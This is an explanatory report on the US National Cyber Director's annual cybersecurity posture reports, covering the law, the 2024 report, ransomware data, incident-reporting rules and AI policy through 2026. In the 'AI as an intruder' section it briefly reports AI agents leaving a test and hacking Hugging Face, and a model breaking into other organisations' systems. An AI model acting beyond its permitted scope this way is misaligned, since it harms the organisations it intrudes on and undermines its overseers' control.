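# The National Cyber Director's annual reports on the cybersecurity posture of the United States

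## What the law requires and what has been published

The National Cyber Director heads a small White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy across the US government. Federal law requires the director to report annually on the country's "cybersecurity posture", which roughly means its ability to withstand serious cyberattacks and recover from them. The first report came out in May 2024, under President Biden. Searches up to early December 2026 found no public edition for 2025 or 2026.

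### The office

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) within the Executive Office of the President in January 2021, as part of that year's defence authorisation act. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at any time. In August 2022 the office had about 55 staff and thought it might reach 75 by the end of September, according to *Leadership Is Needed to Address Cybersecurity Threats and Challenges*, a briefing by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The director can also borrow staff from other agencies for up to three years.

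The director coordinates federal cybersecurity work but cannot give agencies orders. Section 1500 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *National Cyber Director*, makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. The director also reviews the relevant agencies' budget proposals, tells agency heads whether the plans fit the national strategy, and can recommend changes to staffing and spending. The agency heads keep all the authority they had before. The section does not give the director power to direct criminal investigations, military operations, embassies or intelligence programmes.

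Some specialists think this is too little. Ma and Montgomery (2025) complained of "weak statutory authorities" in US cyber policy in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, and made stronger powers for ONCD the first of their five recommendations. They were writing for the group that succeeded the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel Congress had set up to rethink cyber defence. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, asked whether the office has the tools to solve the coordination problem Congress created it for.

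### The two reporting duties

Section 1500 sets two separate annual reporting duties. Paragraph (c)(1)(C)(vi) requires the posture report, which goes to the President, the national security adviser and Congress. It must cover the country's cybersecurity posture, the effectiveness of national cyber policy and strategy, and the status of their implementation by federal agencies. Paragraph (c)(1)(G) requires a report to Congress alone on cybersecurity threats and issues facing the country, including new technologies that may affect national security, economic prosperity or law enforcement.

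The threat report and the posture report are easy to confuse, and one is easy to overlook. GAO's 2022 table of the director's main responsibilities included the threat report but not the posture report. The distinction matters because the posture report is much harder to write. Reporting implementation status is mostly a matter of recording whether agencies have taken steps such as publishing a rule. To show that a policy was effective, the director needs evidence that something changed because of it. An assessment of posture must also cover the whole country, where private companies own most of the important networks.

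Congress defined cybersecurity posture in the U.S. Code as the "ability" to identify, protect against, detect, respond to and recover from an intrusion that could amount to a cyberattack or campaign "of significant consequence". Such an attack might seriously disrupt a federal information system, or harm computers that support critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water and hospitals, whose failure would harm the country). Large thefts of money, trade secrets or personal data for gain also qualify, as does anything else that significantly threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. The test is "purpose or effect", so an intrusion can qualify before it does any damage.

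Crime figures and lists of major incidents are evidence of whether posture has improved, but they are not enough on their own to show it, because the number of attacks can change for reasons other than the ability to defend against them. If police abroad arrest a ransomware gang, American hospitals might suffer fewer attacks the following year, yet they may be no better at keeping out the next gang or restoring their systems afterwards. Attacks can also rise while defenders get faster at catching them.

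Congress specified little beyond the definition. The law requires a report annually but sets no due date, no metrics, and no penalty for failing to produce the report. It does not require the director to compare one year with the last or to publish the report, so a director who sent Congress a classified document every December would seem to comply.

The statute lists the posture report among the ways the director leads the coordination of national cyber strategy. The director is therefore responsible both for making the strategy work and for assessing whether it does. This doesn't make the assessment wrong, but an independent check has to come from outside audits.

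### The 2024 report

Harry Coker Jr., Biden's second Senate-confirmed director, released the Office of the National Cyber Director's *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* on 7 May 2024. In a statement carried by MeriTalk, he called it the government's first national-level report on the state of American cybersecurity. The 37-page report covers calendar year 2023 and developments in early 2024.

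On its opening page Coker's office cited both paragraphs of the statute and combined the two duties in one document. The body has three parts:

- "The Strategic Environment" serves mainly as the threat report. It starts with long-standing weaknesses, among them insecure internet protocols and a shortage of trained staff, and goes on to five trends of 2023, from attacks on critical infrastructure to artificial intelligence.
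- "Current Efforts" describes what federal agencies did, under twelve headings, with a table of tasks and the agency responsible for each.
- "Future Outlook" covers what the government meant to do next, such as putting new incident-reporting requirements into force.

The first part is five pages long and the second is twenty. The Office of the National Cyber Director said it looked beyond the attackers because threat is only one component of risk, and the government has more direct control over vulnerabilities and the damage a successful attack does. That is a sensible way to think about posture, but most of the twenty pages concern government activity, and none of the three parts is organized around the five abilities in the legal definition.

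The office stated its central claim in the executive summary: "Over the past year, U.S. national cybersecurity posture improved". It attributed the improvement to steady progress on the National Cybersecurity Strategy that Biden had issued in March 2023, and reported that 33 of the 36 tasks then due were complete. The White House (2024) repeated the claim and the count in its fact sheet on the day of release.

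This argument is weaker than it looks because it infers better posture, the first subject the law requires the report to cover, from implementation, the third, without showing that the completed tasks made the country better able to stop or survive an intrusion. "Improved" also implies a comparison, and there was no earlier edition to compare with. Coker was more guarded in the covering letter, where he called the threats "daunting", conceded that "our defenses are not impregnable" and spoke of learning from "where we fell short".

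### What the 2023 Strategy was trying to change

The claim of improvement relies on the 2023 Strategy, which the Office of the National Cyber Director summarised as two "fundamental shifts" in how the country allocates roles, responsibilities and resources in cyberspace.

One concerns who carries the burden of defence. Much of it falls on end users, such as the employee who must spot a fraudulent email or the small clinic that must install every software update on time. They are often the least able to do it. A clinic cannot repair a flaw in software it bought, but the company that wrote the software can repair it for every customer at once. The strategy was meant to move responsibility to the "most capable and best-positioned actors" in both government and business.

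The other shift concerns incentives, which the authors wanted to tilt towards long-term investment in resilience. The economic problem behind it is familiar. As Ferren, in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, explained it, companies spend too little on security because customers, business partners and the public bear much of the cost of a breach. The 2023 Strategy offered several remedies:

- modern security regulation for critical infrastructure;
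- labels that let buyers tell a secure device from an insecure one;
- a liability regime for software;
- coordinated investment in standards and research, to remove widespread technical weaknesses at the source.

The administration published an Implementation Plan for the National Cybersecurity Strategy in July 2023. It contained 69 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a due date. Version 2, published with the 2024 report, added 31 more. Many of the early tasks were preparatory, such as ONCD's task to "explore approaches" to a software liability framework.

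Changes of this kind take years, because a liability regime has to become law and manufacturers have to redesign products before customers benefit. By May 2024 the strategy was fourteen months old, and the office wrote that the initial actions "set the foundation" for later investment. Those actions may have helped at the margin, but they probably weren't the main cause of better national defences during 2023, when other federal work was also going on. The report's account of the strategy gives more reason to expect future improvement than to conclude that defences had already improved.

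The first edition could still be useful as a baseline if a second followed. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Unpacking the National Cyber Director's Posture Report* welcomed it as a benchmark that would let policymakers track progress from year to year.

### The record since May 2024

No public edition for 2025 or 2026 has been found. On 1 December 2026, the White House's news page for ONCD listed two items, one on the Senate's confirmation of Sean Cairncross as director in August 2025 and one on the release of President Trump's cyber strategy in March 2026.

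The most direct public comment comes from Matthew Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In March 2026 he wrote that the director must report to Congress each year on cybersecurity threats, "an obligation the administration does not appear to have met". No public reply from ONCD has turned up. Ferren's wording matches the duty in paragraph (G) to report on threats. He did not mention the duty in (C)(vi) to report on posture, but Coker had used one document for both duties, so the missing public edition bears on both.

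The public has no second edition of the report, and so no official year-on-year comparison. The law allows the report to go unpublished, so Congress could have received a second edition that outsiders have never seen, but no source establishes whether it did.

Reporting was irregular before Trump returned to office. Congress imposed the duty in January 2021, and the Senate confirmed the first director that June, but the first edition came out in May 2024, more than three years after the law. A new office needs time to hire people, and the 2023 Strategy, which the report assesses, did not exist for the office's first two years. Even so, the law requires a report every year, and only one has been made public in nearly six years under two administrations.

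### Why the 2026 Strategy is no substitute

The nearest thing to a successor is President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America, released on 6 March 2026. It has just four pages of substance by Ferren's count, about a seventh of the length of Biden's strategy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), a briefing from Congress's in-house research staff, lists its six pillars:

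- shaping adversaries' behaviour;
- "common sense" regulation;
- modernising federal networks;
- securing critical infrastructure;
- staying ahead in emerging technologies;
- building a skilled workforce.

A strategy sets out what an administration intends to do, while a posture report is supposed to assess the state of the country's cybersecurity and whether the policy worked. Cairncross described the 2026 strategy as a high-level statement of intent, with action items to come.

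The strategy also covers threats only briefly. It discusses only cybercrime specifically and does not mention China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Ferren wrote that detailed threat assessments belong in the annual reports and not necessarily in a strategy, but that justifies the omission only if the annual reports exist.

The strategy also lacks the kind of plan that made the 2024 report possible. Coker's office could count finished tasks because the Implementation Plan had listed them in advance, with agencies and dates. Cairncross had said that an action plan would accompany the 2026 Strategy, but none appeared to be out when the Congressional Research Service wrote on 11 March. Ferren expected the administration to act through a series of separate executive orders instead, starting with one on cybercrime that came out with the strategy. A later posture report could track those orders, but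 it would not measure the same thing as the 2024 report.

One problem with the series as a whole is that the law asks how well national strategy is working, and the strategy changes with the president. Some themes continue, and the Congressional Research Service saw earlier policy mirrored in all six pillars of the 2026 Strategy. Other themes get less attention. Biden's strategy and the 2024 report both discussed work with allies and partners, but NIPP's *Proceedings April 2026* (2026) pointed out that the 2026 Strategy refers to it only tangentially. Only the country's cybersecurity posture itself carries over from one administration to the next, and Congress prescribed no way to measure it.

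### A change of director

On 19 November 2026 Trump picked Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Cairncross. Accounts of his departure conflict. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, called it amicable and reported that Cairncross did not want to serve two more years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reported that he had lost favour in clashes with other officials over AI security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director*, cited a source who said that Trump "fully supported" firing him.

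Davies is not yet the director, despite the headline of the White House's *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026). She was first meant to be acting director, but within days Trump decided to nominate her for the permanent post, according to Matishak's *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* (2026). The nomination went to the Senate on 30 November. Federal rules bar a formal nominee from holding the same job in an acting capacity, according to Webindia123's *Trump sends 10 nominations to Senate* (2026), so Davies is a senior adviser in the office until the Senate votes.

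Jay Clayton, the acting director, is also Director of National Intelligence. He coordinates the government's approach to AI as well (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). His intelligence office produces the Annual Threat Assessment, which Coker's staff drew on for their account of foreign adversaries in 2024. If a new posture report appears before the Senate confirms Davies, Clayton will presumably be responsible for both documents.

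## The threat assessment: incidents, intelligence judgements and crime figures

In its threat assessment, the Office of the National Cyber Director considered together what adversaries can do and intend to do, how widespread and serious the weaknesses in US systems are, and what policies and procedures the country uses against both. Looking only at adversaries would miss differences in risk between their targets. For example, two hospitals can face the same criminal gang, but one that keeps offline copies of its patient records runs a much lower risk than one that doesn't.

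This approach fits the legal definition of posture, but the office used it only to choose topics. It did not score the three components or estimate how likely a serious attack was, so the assessment does not show whether the risk rose or fell in 2023.

### Weaknesses older than 2023

The office first described long-standing problems that help attackers of every kind. Attackers can exploit a flaw before the software's maker has written a patch and customers have installed it. They can reach many victims at once because networks depend on one another, and they often avoid punishment because investigators struggle to prove who was responsible.

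Bad programming habits also help attackers. In languages such as C, a faulty program can read or overwrite memory it should never touch, and attackers use such mistakes to steal data or run their own code. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors, but many developers still use unsafe ones.

Some of the internet's basic infrastructure is also insecure. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to exchange routes for traffic, and an attacker who announces a false route can divert other people's data. The office also identified old mobile networks and outdated encryption as weaknesses. It warned that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break many of the encryption methods that now protect bank payments and health records.

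Companies that run critical infrastructure increasingly rent computing from cloud providers. The office thought this could make security better and cheaper, but when many organisations share a provider, one failure can affect them all. A company that keeps some systems in-house and others in the cloud may also find it harder to track who did what, which makes it easier for intruders to hide. The office cited China's compromise of US government communications in 2023 as an example of why complete records matter.

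Dependence on shared suppliers extends beyond cloud services. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, attackers hit an American satellite communications company, apparently to disrupt Ukrainian telecommunications. The attack also caused outages in computer systems used by thousands of European wind turbines.

The country was also short of trained cybersecurity staff, and the office admitted that American efforts to train more had "lacked the scale and coordination" to meet demand.

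The list is plausible but has almost no numbers. The office did not estimate how much important software uses unsafe languages, how many networks remain open to false routes or how many organisations share a cloud provider. That makes the report a poor baseline for judging whether these problems have shrunk by the time of a later edition.

### Chinese access to critical infrastructure

The office then described five trends of 2023, the last of which was artificial intelligence. The most serious concerned China. States have long "pre-positioned" for cyberattacks by breaking into systems and keeping the access for later use, but the office called China's activity a threat "unlike any America has previously faced". In 2023 one Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, broke into American critical infrastructure and similar systems in the Indo-Pacific. Another, BlackTech, broke into routers, which direct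 traffic between networks, and used them to reach a wide variety of American and Japanese infrastructure.

The office inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose from its targets. The American organisations that the group entered offered little of intelligence value, but access to them could allow an attacker to disrupt the systems that run physical equipment. Someone who controlled a local water company's computers, for example, might be able to cut off the water during a war. The office concluded that China wanted to hold infrastructure at risk and influence American decisions in a crisis.

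This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because attackers can use an organisation with no secrets of its own to reach one that has them. The argument is weaker for BlackTech, because the office described the group's tools and the range of its victims but did not claim that those victims lacked intelligence value. It still cited both groups as evidence of the same intention.

American intelligence agencies have since stood by the judgement. According to MeriTalk, their 2025 Annual Threat Assessment described Volt Typhoon as a campaign to prepare attacks "during crisis or conflict". In the 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that China and Russia were still pre-positioning. But these assessments don't independently confirm the judgement, since Coker's staff had relied on the 2024 edition. The judgement is also hard to refute, because if China is keeping its access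 for a crisis, one would expect years without an attack.

### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024, it became public that another Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, had breached American telecommunications companies. The intelligence agencies listed it alongside Volt Typhoon in their 2025 assessment.

The office could hardly have published details of a campaign that was not yet public. But its executive summary also described the trend as states compromising infrastructure "with no inherent espionage value". That description excludes telephone networks, which are critical infrastructure but have enormous espionage value because so many people's calls and messages pass through them. The office had warned about old mobile networks in its list of long-standing weaknesses, but it did not single out telecommunications companies as a target for foreign spies.

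Coker's priorities did not change at once. In an October 2024 news story, reposted by Dissent (2024) as *National cyber director warns of ransomware, Chinese infrastructure attacks and cyber supply chain concerns*, he still led with Volt Typhoon despite several newer disclosures about Chinese hacking. That is defensible if sabotaging a power grid would do more harm than spying on phone calls, but an intruder who enters a network to spy might later use the same access to shut it down. The security firm Recorded Future (2026) reported that RedMike, its name for Salt Typhoon, gained access to telecommunications systems selectively and held it quietly for intelligence value. The firm also described this as pre-positioning by attackers ready to "pivot quickly" when the moment suited them.

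The 2026 assessment is less specific than the 2024 report about any of this. It names neither Volt Typhoon nor Salt Typhoon, and BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* criticised the omission for understating the urgency of the threat. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) also criticised the agencies for understating cyber risks. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defended the general wording against such criticism and argued that putting cyber threats above others could distort spending.

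Outsiders can check a claim about a named campaign much more easily than one about "China" in general. Coker's office named two campaigns, and no later public edition of the posture report has updated the list.

The office paid less attention to weaker adversaries, mentioning Iran and North Korea only in passing in its threat assessment. In March 2026 the US Intelligence Community estimated that North Korea takes at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes, and reported that its hackers were expanding their ransomware attacks. The agencies also noted that a group linked to Iran had claimed an attack on an American medical technology company on 11 March, in retaliation for US attacks on Iran. The group said it had erased 200,000 systems and taken 50 terabytes of data. Those figures are the group's own, but the incident fits poorly with the office's assessment,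 in which it treated disruption by foreign states mainly as something China was preparing for a future crisis.

### Suppliers and spyware

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker breaks into one supplier in order to reach its customers. The Office of the National Cyber Director gave three cases from 2023:

- Early in the year, attackers compromised a popular business communications product.
- Later, intruders at a widely used identity-management firm put themselves in a position to steal passwords and session tokens, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in. These could have opened the systems of thousands of customers.
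- In December, Russia's foreign intelligence service targeted servers that programmers use to build and test software, "presumably" to tamper with the code.

The cases show clearly how one break-in can expose thousands of organisations. They don't establish the office's claim that such attacks were becoming more common, because it gave no count for 2023 or any earlier year. Coker still named software suppliers among his main worries in October 2024, but his priorities are weak evidence of the trend.

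There is even less evidence on commercial spyware. Private companies sell this software to governments, which use it to break into phones and other devices without the owner's knowledge. The office wrote that a growing number of governments, democratic as well as authoritarian, had misused it, and that some foreign governments had used it against US officials. It named no vendor, victim or country. Recorded Future found mercenary spyware still in use in 2025, embedded "where oversight was weakest". Neither source measured the growth in misuse.

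### The ransomware figures

Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The office said that gangs increasingly also threaten to publish the data, and that criminals divide the work, with some writing the software, others breaking in and others collecting the money. Ransomware was the only trend for which the office gave statistics. Reports of ransomware to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose 22% in 2023, and the cost of the incidents rose 74%. If both figures cover the same cases, the average cost per report rose by about 43% (1.74 / 1.22 ≈ 1.43).

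The FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* has the same increase in cost but a smaller increase in complaints. Complaints rose 18%, from 2,385 to 2,825, and losses rose from $34.4 million to $59.6 million. The average loss per complaint therefore rose by about 47%, from roughly $14,400 to $21,100.

Neither document explains the gap. The office may have picked up the wrong number, since 22% is also the FBI's figure for the rise in losses from all internet crime. Or it may have counted only complaints from Americans, since it referred to reports "from American victims" and the FBI's website also takes complaints from abroad. If so, the 43% is meaningless, because it divides losses from all victims by reports from Americans alone. The FBI's own material also contains small mismatches. In its letter introducing the 2024 figures, the FBI put the rise in ransomware complaints at 9%, but the published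 counts give about 12%.

The choice of starting year matters more than the four-point difference. The office said that ransomware had dipped in 2022, but not by how much. Complaints fell by 36% that year, so even after rising in 2023 they were 24% below their 2021 level.

Later figures make the trend in losses look even less reliable. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the totals for 2025, and SC Media's *Cyber-enabled fraud, ransomware losses spike, FBI reports* gives those for 2024.

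| Year | Ransomware complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,729 | $49.2 million | $13,200 |
| 2022 | 2,385 | $34.4 million | $14,400 |
| 2023 | 2,825 | $59.6 million | $21,100 |
| 2024 | 3,156 | about $12 million | about $4,000 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | $32.3 million | $9,000 |

Between 2023 and 2025 complaints rose by 28% while losses fell by 46%. The office's judgement that ransomware was a persistent threat has held up, but the rise in cost it reported did not last. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote in 2026 that gangs were shifting to faster attacks in higher volume, which would fit with more complaints and smaller losses. But reported losses fell by about 80% in 2024 and then more than doubled in 2025, and the real harm from ransomware is unlikely to have changed that much. The loss figures probably depend heavily on whether a few large victims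 reported and what they included.

The FBI's ransomware loss figures also leave out most of the damage. According to the FBI, they exclude lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and the fees of outside firms that clean up afterwards. Some victims report no loss at all. A hospital that refused to pay and cancelled operations for a week could be counted as one complaint with no recorded loss.

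Voluntary complaints still give a minimum number of incidents and help investigators recognise which gangs are active. They also show which kinds of organisation are being attacked. In 2023, 1,193 of the complaints came from critical infrastructure organisations, with healthcare the largest group at 249.

Complaint counts can't show how many attacks took place, and they show a trend only if the share of victims who report stays about the same. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware gang's systems, it found that only about 20% of the gang's victims had reported to law enforcement. If reporting across all gangs had risen from 20% to just under 24%, complaints would have grown by 18% even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

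The Office of the National Cyber Director acknowledged that comprehensive data on ransomware was "difficult to obtain" because victims were reluctant to share information and reporting requirements were still evolving.

### The missing reporting rule

It was referring mainly to the requirements of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure, to write the detailed rule. Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* reports an estimate that the proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations.

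CISA's cyber incident reporting rule is now more than a year late. The agency published its proposal in April 2024 and had 18 months to finish the rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). By August 2025 it was aiming for May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). A shutdown of CISA's parent department then delayed the rule, and by July it was expected in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA sent the final text to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The text was still under review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

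One difficulty is that many companies already report incidents to other federal regulators. Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower rule that matched existing ones more closely. Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into this problem, in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A narrower rule would be cheaper to comply with but would leave more incidents uncounted.

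For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Mascellino reported that the agency introduced a more detailed form in November 2026, with questions about the type of incident and the attackers' methods. This should make each report more useful, but no more victims are required to file one. Two and a half years after Coker's office admitted that the data were poor, a second edition of the posture report would still have to rely on much the same voluntary complaints.

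Compulsory reporting will also need at least two full years under the same rule before yearly totals can be soundly compared. The first year's total will probably jump simply because more victims have to report, so comparing it with the earlier voluntary counts would mean little.

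## Artificial intelligence: the report's judgements and what followed

The Office of the National Cyber Director's 2024 report covers artificial intelligence in about a page, as the last of five trends. Most of that page is about what AI might do later, and the technology has changed so much since then that we can now use the page to judge the office's foresight.

### What AI did and what it might do

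The office described only a few defensive uses as established. Security teams had long used machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, to process data, filter email and recognise malware.

The other defensive uses in the report were possibilities. New tools "could eventually" spot unusual network traffic, help coordinate the defence of complex systems and ease the shortage of trained staff. Programmers might use AI to find flaws in new code and suggest repairs. As the tools matured, AI might also rewrite existing programs in memory-safe languages. This use was potentially the most valuable, because rewriting a large program by hand can take years.

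The office wrote that language models could already produce persuasive text, images, audio and video quickly, cheaply and in different languages. Criminals and activists with little money or skill "may use" them for influence campaigns or for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malware). A gang that writes poor English could, for example, send a hospital's accounts department a convincing letter from a supplier. The office treated surveillance and censorship as a present danger because AI was helping authoritarian governments target journalists and dissidents. It also warned that AI might make it easier to extract and exploit personal data.

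These expectations were sensible, but the office supported none of them with a test result, a named incident or a count. It did not estimate how many phishing messages AI had written in 2023, or how well any AI tool detected intruders. It also put no dates on its forecasts. "Eventually" could mean one year or ten, so almost no later event could prove the office wrong.

The report's list of risks leaves out attackers who use AI to find flaws in software. The omission is odd, because the office listed the same ability as a benefit to programmers. Programmers can scan new code before releasing it, but in software already in use, AI could give attackers more time to exploit flaws before they are patched. The public models of early 2024 were much weaker at finding flaws than later ones, which may explain the omission. But the office knew that the government wanted AI tools for this work, because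 later in the same report it described the programme to build them.

### Executive Order 14110 and the cloud rule

That programme came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Three parts of the order dealt with cybersecurity. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, withdrawing the instructions in all three parts. In June 2026 he addressed much the same subjects in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

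| Subject | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software | A programme to develop AI tools that find and fix flaws in critical software | A clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and prioritise patches |
| Critical infrastructure | An AI safety and security board, and guidelines for owners and operators | Help for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in getting AI tools for defence |
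| AI developers | Compulsory reports to the Commerce Department on how developers of certain models defend against sophisticated attackers | Voluntary government access to powerful models before their release |

The two presidents had similar aims on software flaws but were acting at different stages. Biden's order was meant to produce tools for finding flaws. By 2026 the tools were finding them, and handling the results had become the harder problem. If several companies scan the same program, someone has to recognise duplicate reports, check that each flaw is real and decide which one the maker should repair first.

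The larger change is that Trump's order does not require AI developers to report on their own defences, whereas Biden wanted to know whether they could keep intruders out of their systems. The order is mainly about what a model can do to other people's systems. It does make protecting American technology from theft a matter of policy, but without a reporting requirement the government has to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

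The office also cited a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. The rule would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to prevent foreign customers from using it for malicious cyber activity. The office presented the rule as part of an effort to stop the abuse of American cloud and AI services, so it recognised that people might misuse AI, even though its list of risks was narrow.

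The cloud rule rested on two executive orders, Biden's and Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term. Revoking Biden's order therefore removed only part of the rule's basis. In May 2024, the rule was still a proposal that no cloud company had to obey. The Implementation Plan required only a proposal, so the office could count the task as finished.

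### Whether models can write secure code

The office made a checkable claim when it wrote that language models had "some fluency" in programming languages but "cannot yet generate commercially useful secure code without human intervention".

That sentence conflates whether models can produce useful software with whether that software is safe. The part about usefulness is out of date. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, now complete long programming jobs, and companies use the resulting code in their products.

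*Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that benchmarks often measure only whether a model's code works and ignore its security. Developers who compete on such benchmarks have an incentive to neglect security.

The *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) from Veracode, a company that sells tools for checking code, tests security directly. Veracode's researchers set 80 tasks in four programming languages. Each task required a model to complete a function from a short description, which it could do in either a safe or an unsafe way. The researchers gave no instructions about security and then scanned the answers for four common types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination of language and flaw.

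Models do badly on two of the four, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code on a website that then runs in other visitors' browsers. In log injection, an attacker inserts false entries into the records a program keeps of its own activity. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* gives average pass rates of about 15% for the first and 12% for the second. TechRadar's opinion piece *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports that even the best models introduced flaws in nearly a third of cases.

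These results support the office's caution about security, but they have limits. Veracode profits when customers worry about their code, and it judged the answers with its own scanner. More importantly, its test measures what a model writes on the first attempt when nobody mentions security. A company can tell the model to write secure code, scan the result automatically and have the model fix whatever the scanner finds, without a human programmer, so a low score on the first attempt does not show that the whole process would fail.

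The test also did not include human-written code for comparison. Human programmers write unsafe code too, which worried the office long before AI arrived. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that experts no longer know whether AI-written code is safer than human code, riskier or just vulnerable in different ways. If so, nobody can yet say whether the spread of AI-written code has improved or weakened the country's cybersecurity posture.

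### AI as an intruder

A model that writes unsafe code can still be good at attacking other people's code. The clearest evidence comes from admissions by AI companies. OpenAI acknowledged that in July 2026 its agents had gone outside a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems, the fourth such incident, according to *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (Starks, 2026).

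The basic facts are probably right, because companies have little reason to invent embarrassing stories like these. The incidents show AI agents getting into real systems when no human attacker had chosen the target. They do not prove that the AI found previously unknown flaws, since intruders often use stolen passwords or flaws that already have a patch. The office's list of risks included nothing like these incidents. The office had expected AI to be used mainly to write deceptive messages at low cost.

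### The response to Mythos

The Trump administration began 2026 more interested in AI's benefits. In its March strategy, it called for rapidly adopting AI agents to defend networks and disrupt adversaries. Ferren noted that this enthusiasm was bipartisan, since former Biden officials had also proposed using AI to find and patch flaws. He complained that the strategy did not address attackers' use of AI, or the gap between what AI could do and the operations the administration had in mind. After the summer's break-ins, his concern about attackers looks stronger and his doubts about AI's capabilities look weaker, although an agent that can break into a network cannot necessarily be trusted to defend one.

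Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, drew more attention to the risks. Some specialists thought the alarm premature, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for action on Mythos and on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5. According to press accounts that Frazier cited, Bessent feared that Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system.

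The result was a draft executive order on cyber defence and on government access to powerful models before their release. Trump called off the signing in May, hours before the ceremony. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it". According to Frazier, David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, reportedly persuaded the president by arguing that AI companies were already cooperating with the government and that the order could slow American innovation while the lead over China was narrow. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross had any warning of the postponement.

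Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. SiliconANGLE called the signed order narrower, while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it "nearly identical" to a draft leaked on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR compared the texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and picked out two notable differences. The maximum period of government access before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary joined the officials whom the agencies must consult. The access period mattered most to AI companies, and some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

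The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive systems, uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer such a model for early government access and help choose the trusted partners that will receive it before others. This is meant to let defenders, such as companies running critical infrastructure, use a powerful model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers can get it.

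*Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) presented the order as a sharp change of course. It is a change for an administration that had boasted of removing constraints on AI developers, but developers can decline to take part, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval.

The agencies had until 2 July to form the clearinghouse and until 1 August to set up the tests and the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, in mid-July. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Egypt Independent, 2026) described its purpose as coordinating defences across critical infrastructure. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity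 clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) reported that it is meant to centralise the sharing and patching of flaws that AI discovers.

Soon afterwards, in August, an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it in September. There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since publishing them could give attackers ideas, but the case for keeping the terms of companies' cooperation secret is weaker. Until those terms are public, outsiders cannot judge how much testing the government gets, and the number of companies that have signed up would be little evidence of whether defences have improved.

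### The National Cyber Director's part

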